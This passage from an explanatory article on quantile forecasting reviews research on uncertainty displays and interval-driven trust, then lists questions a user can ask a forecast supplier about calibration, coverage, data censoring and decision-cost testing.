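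Practice probably mattered too. Fernandes and colleagues found that decisions made with the best displays improved by about 5 percentage points over the trials. A planner who sets production once a season gets this kind of feedback much less often than a daily commuter.

Better displays do not always change people's decisions. The 2021 review describes a shipping task in which people saw uncertain ice thickness as many possible lines, a fan of quartiles and extremes around the median, a box plot, or a percentage in text. They made much the same decisions with all four.

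A spread can also influence people without improving their decisions. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) let participants choose between their own forecast and an advisor's. In all but one of the studies, participants were more likely to choose the advisor's forecast when it came with a confidence interval, although the difference was not always statistically significant. This is useful if the interval is sound. But a user who trusts a forecast more because it has an interval has learned nothing about the interval's coverage, and could trust the narrow forecaster as much as the ideal one.

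### Questions for a supplier of quantile forecasts

A user should first tell the forecast supplier what one unit too many and one unit too few would each cost, or which quantile level those costs imply. The user can then ask the following questions to guard against particular failures.

1. Which quantile levels does the model learn, and what does the software return for other levels? The released software for t0-alpha returned the 0.9 quantile to anyone who asked for the 0.99 quantile.
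2. What share of new outcomes fell at or below each quantile separately? The interval from 79.3 to 132.9 contained 80% of outcomes, but both of its ends were at the wrong level.
3. How many independent cases does that share rest on? With 100 forecasts, a user will miss a drop in true coverage from 90% to 85% two times in three.
4. What was the coverage at my forecast horizon and in the cases where I would act? When Moirai-Small predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 0.1 quantile, although its average coverage looked excellent.
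5. How did the forecasts perform when conditions last changed? Coverage of the 95% intervals for COVID-19 cases fell below 50% in several waves.
6. Does the training data record the quantity I care about? Sales from the shop that always stocked 110 units understated demand.
7. Can you forecast the total for the period my decision covers? Adding two daily 0.9 quantiles gave 251 units, when the 0.9 quantile of the two-day total was 236.
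8. What would my past decisions have cost with your quantiles, and what would they have cost with a simple rule? Sagaert (2018) describes accuracy measures as proxies for the costs of decisions and prefers to measure the effect on decisions directly, which he did by simulating a manufacturer's inventory. The same test would have warned the shop with costs of 3 and 2 that the overly wide forecast was worse than ordering the median.
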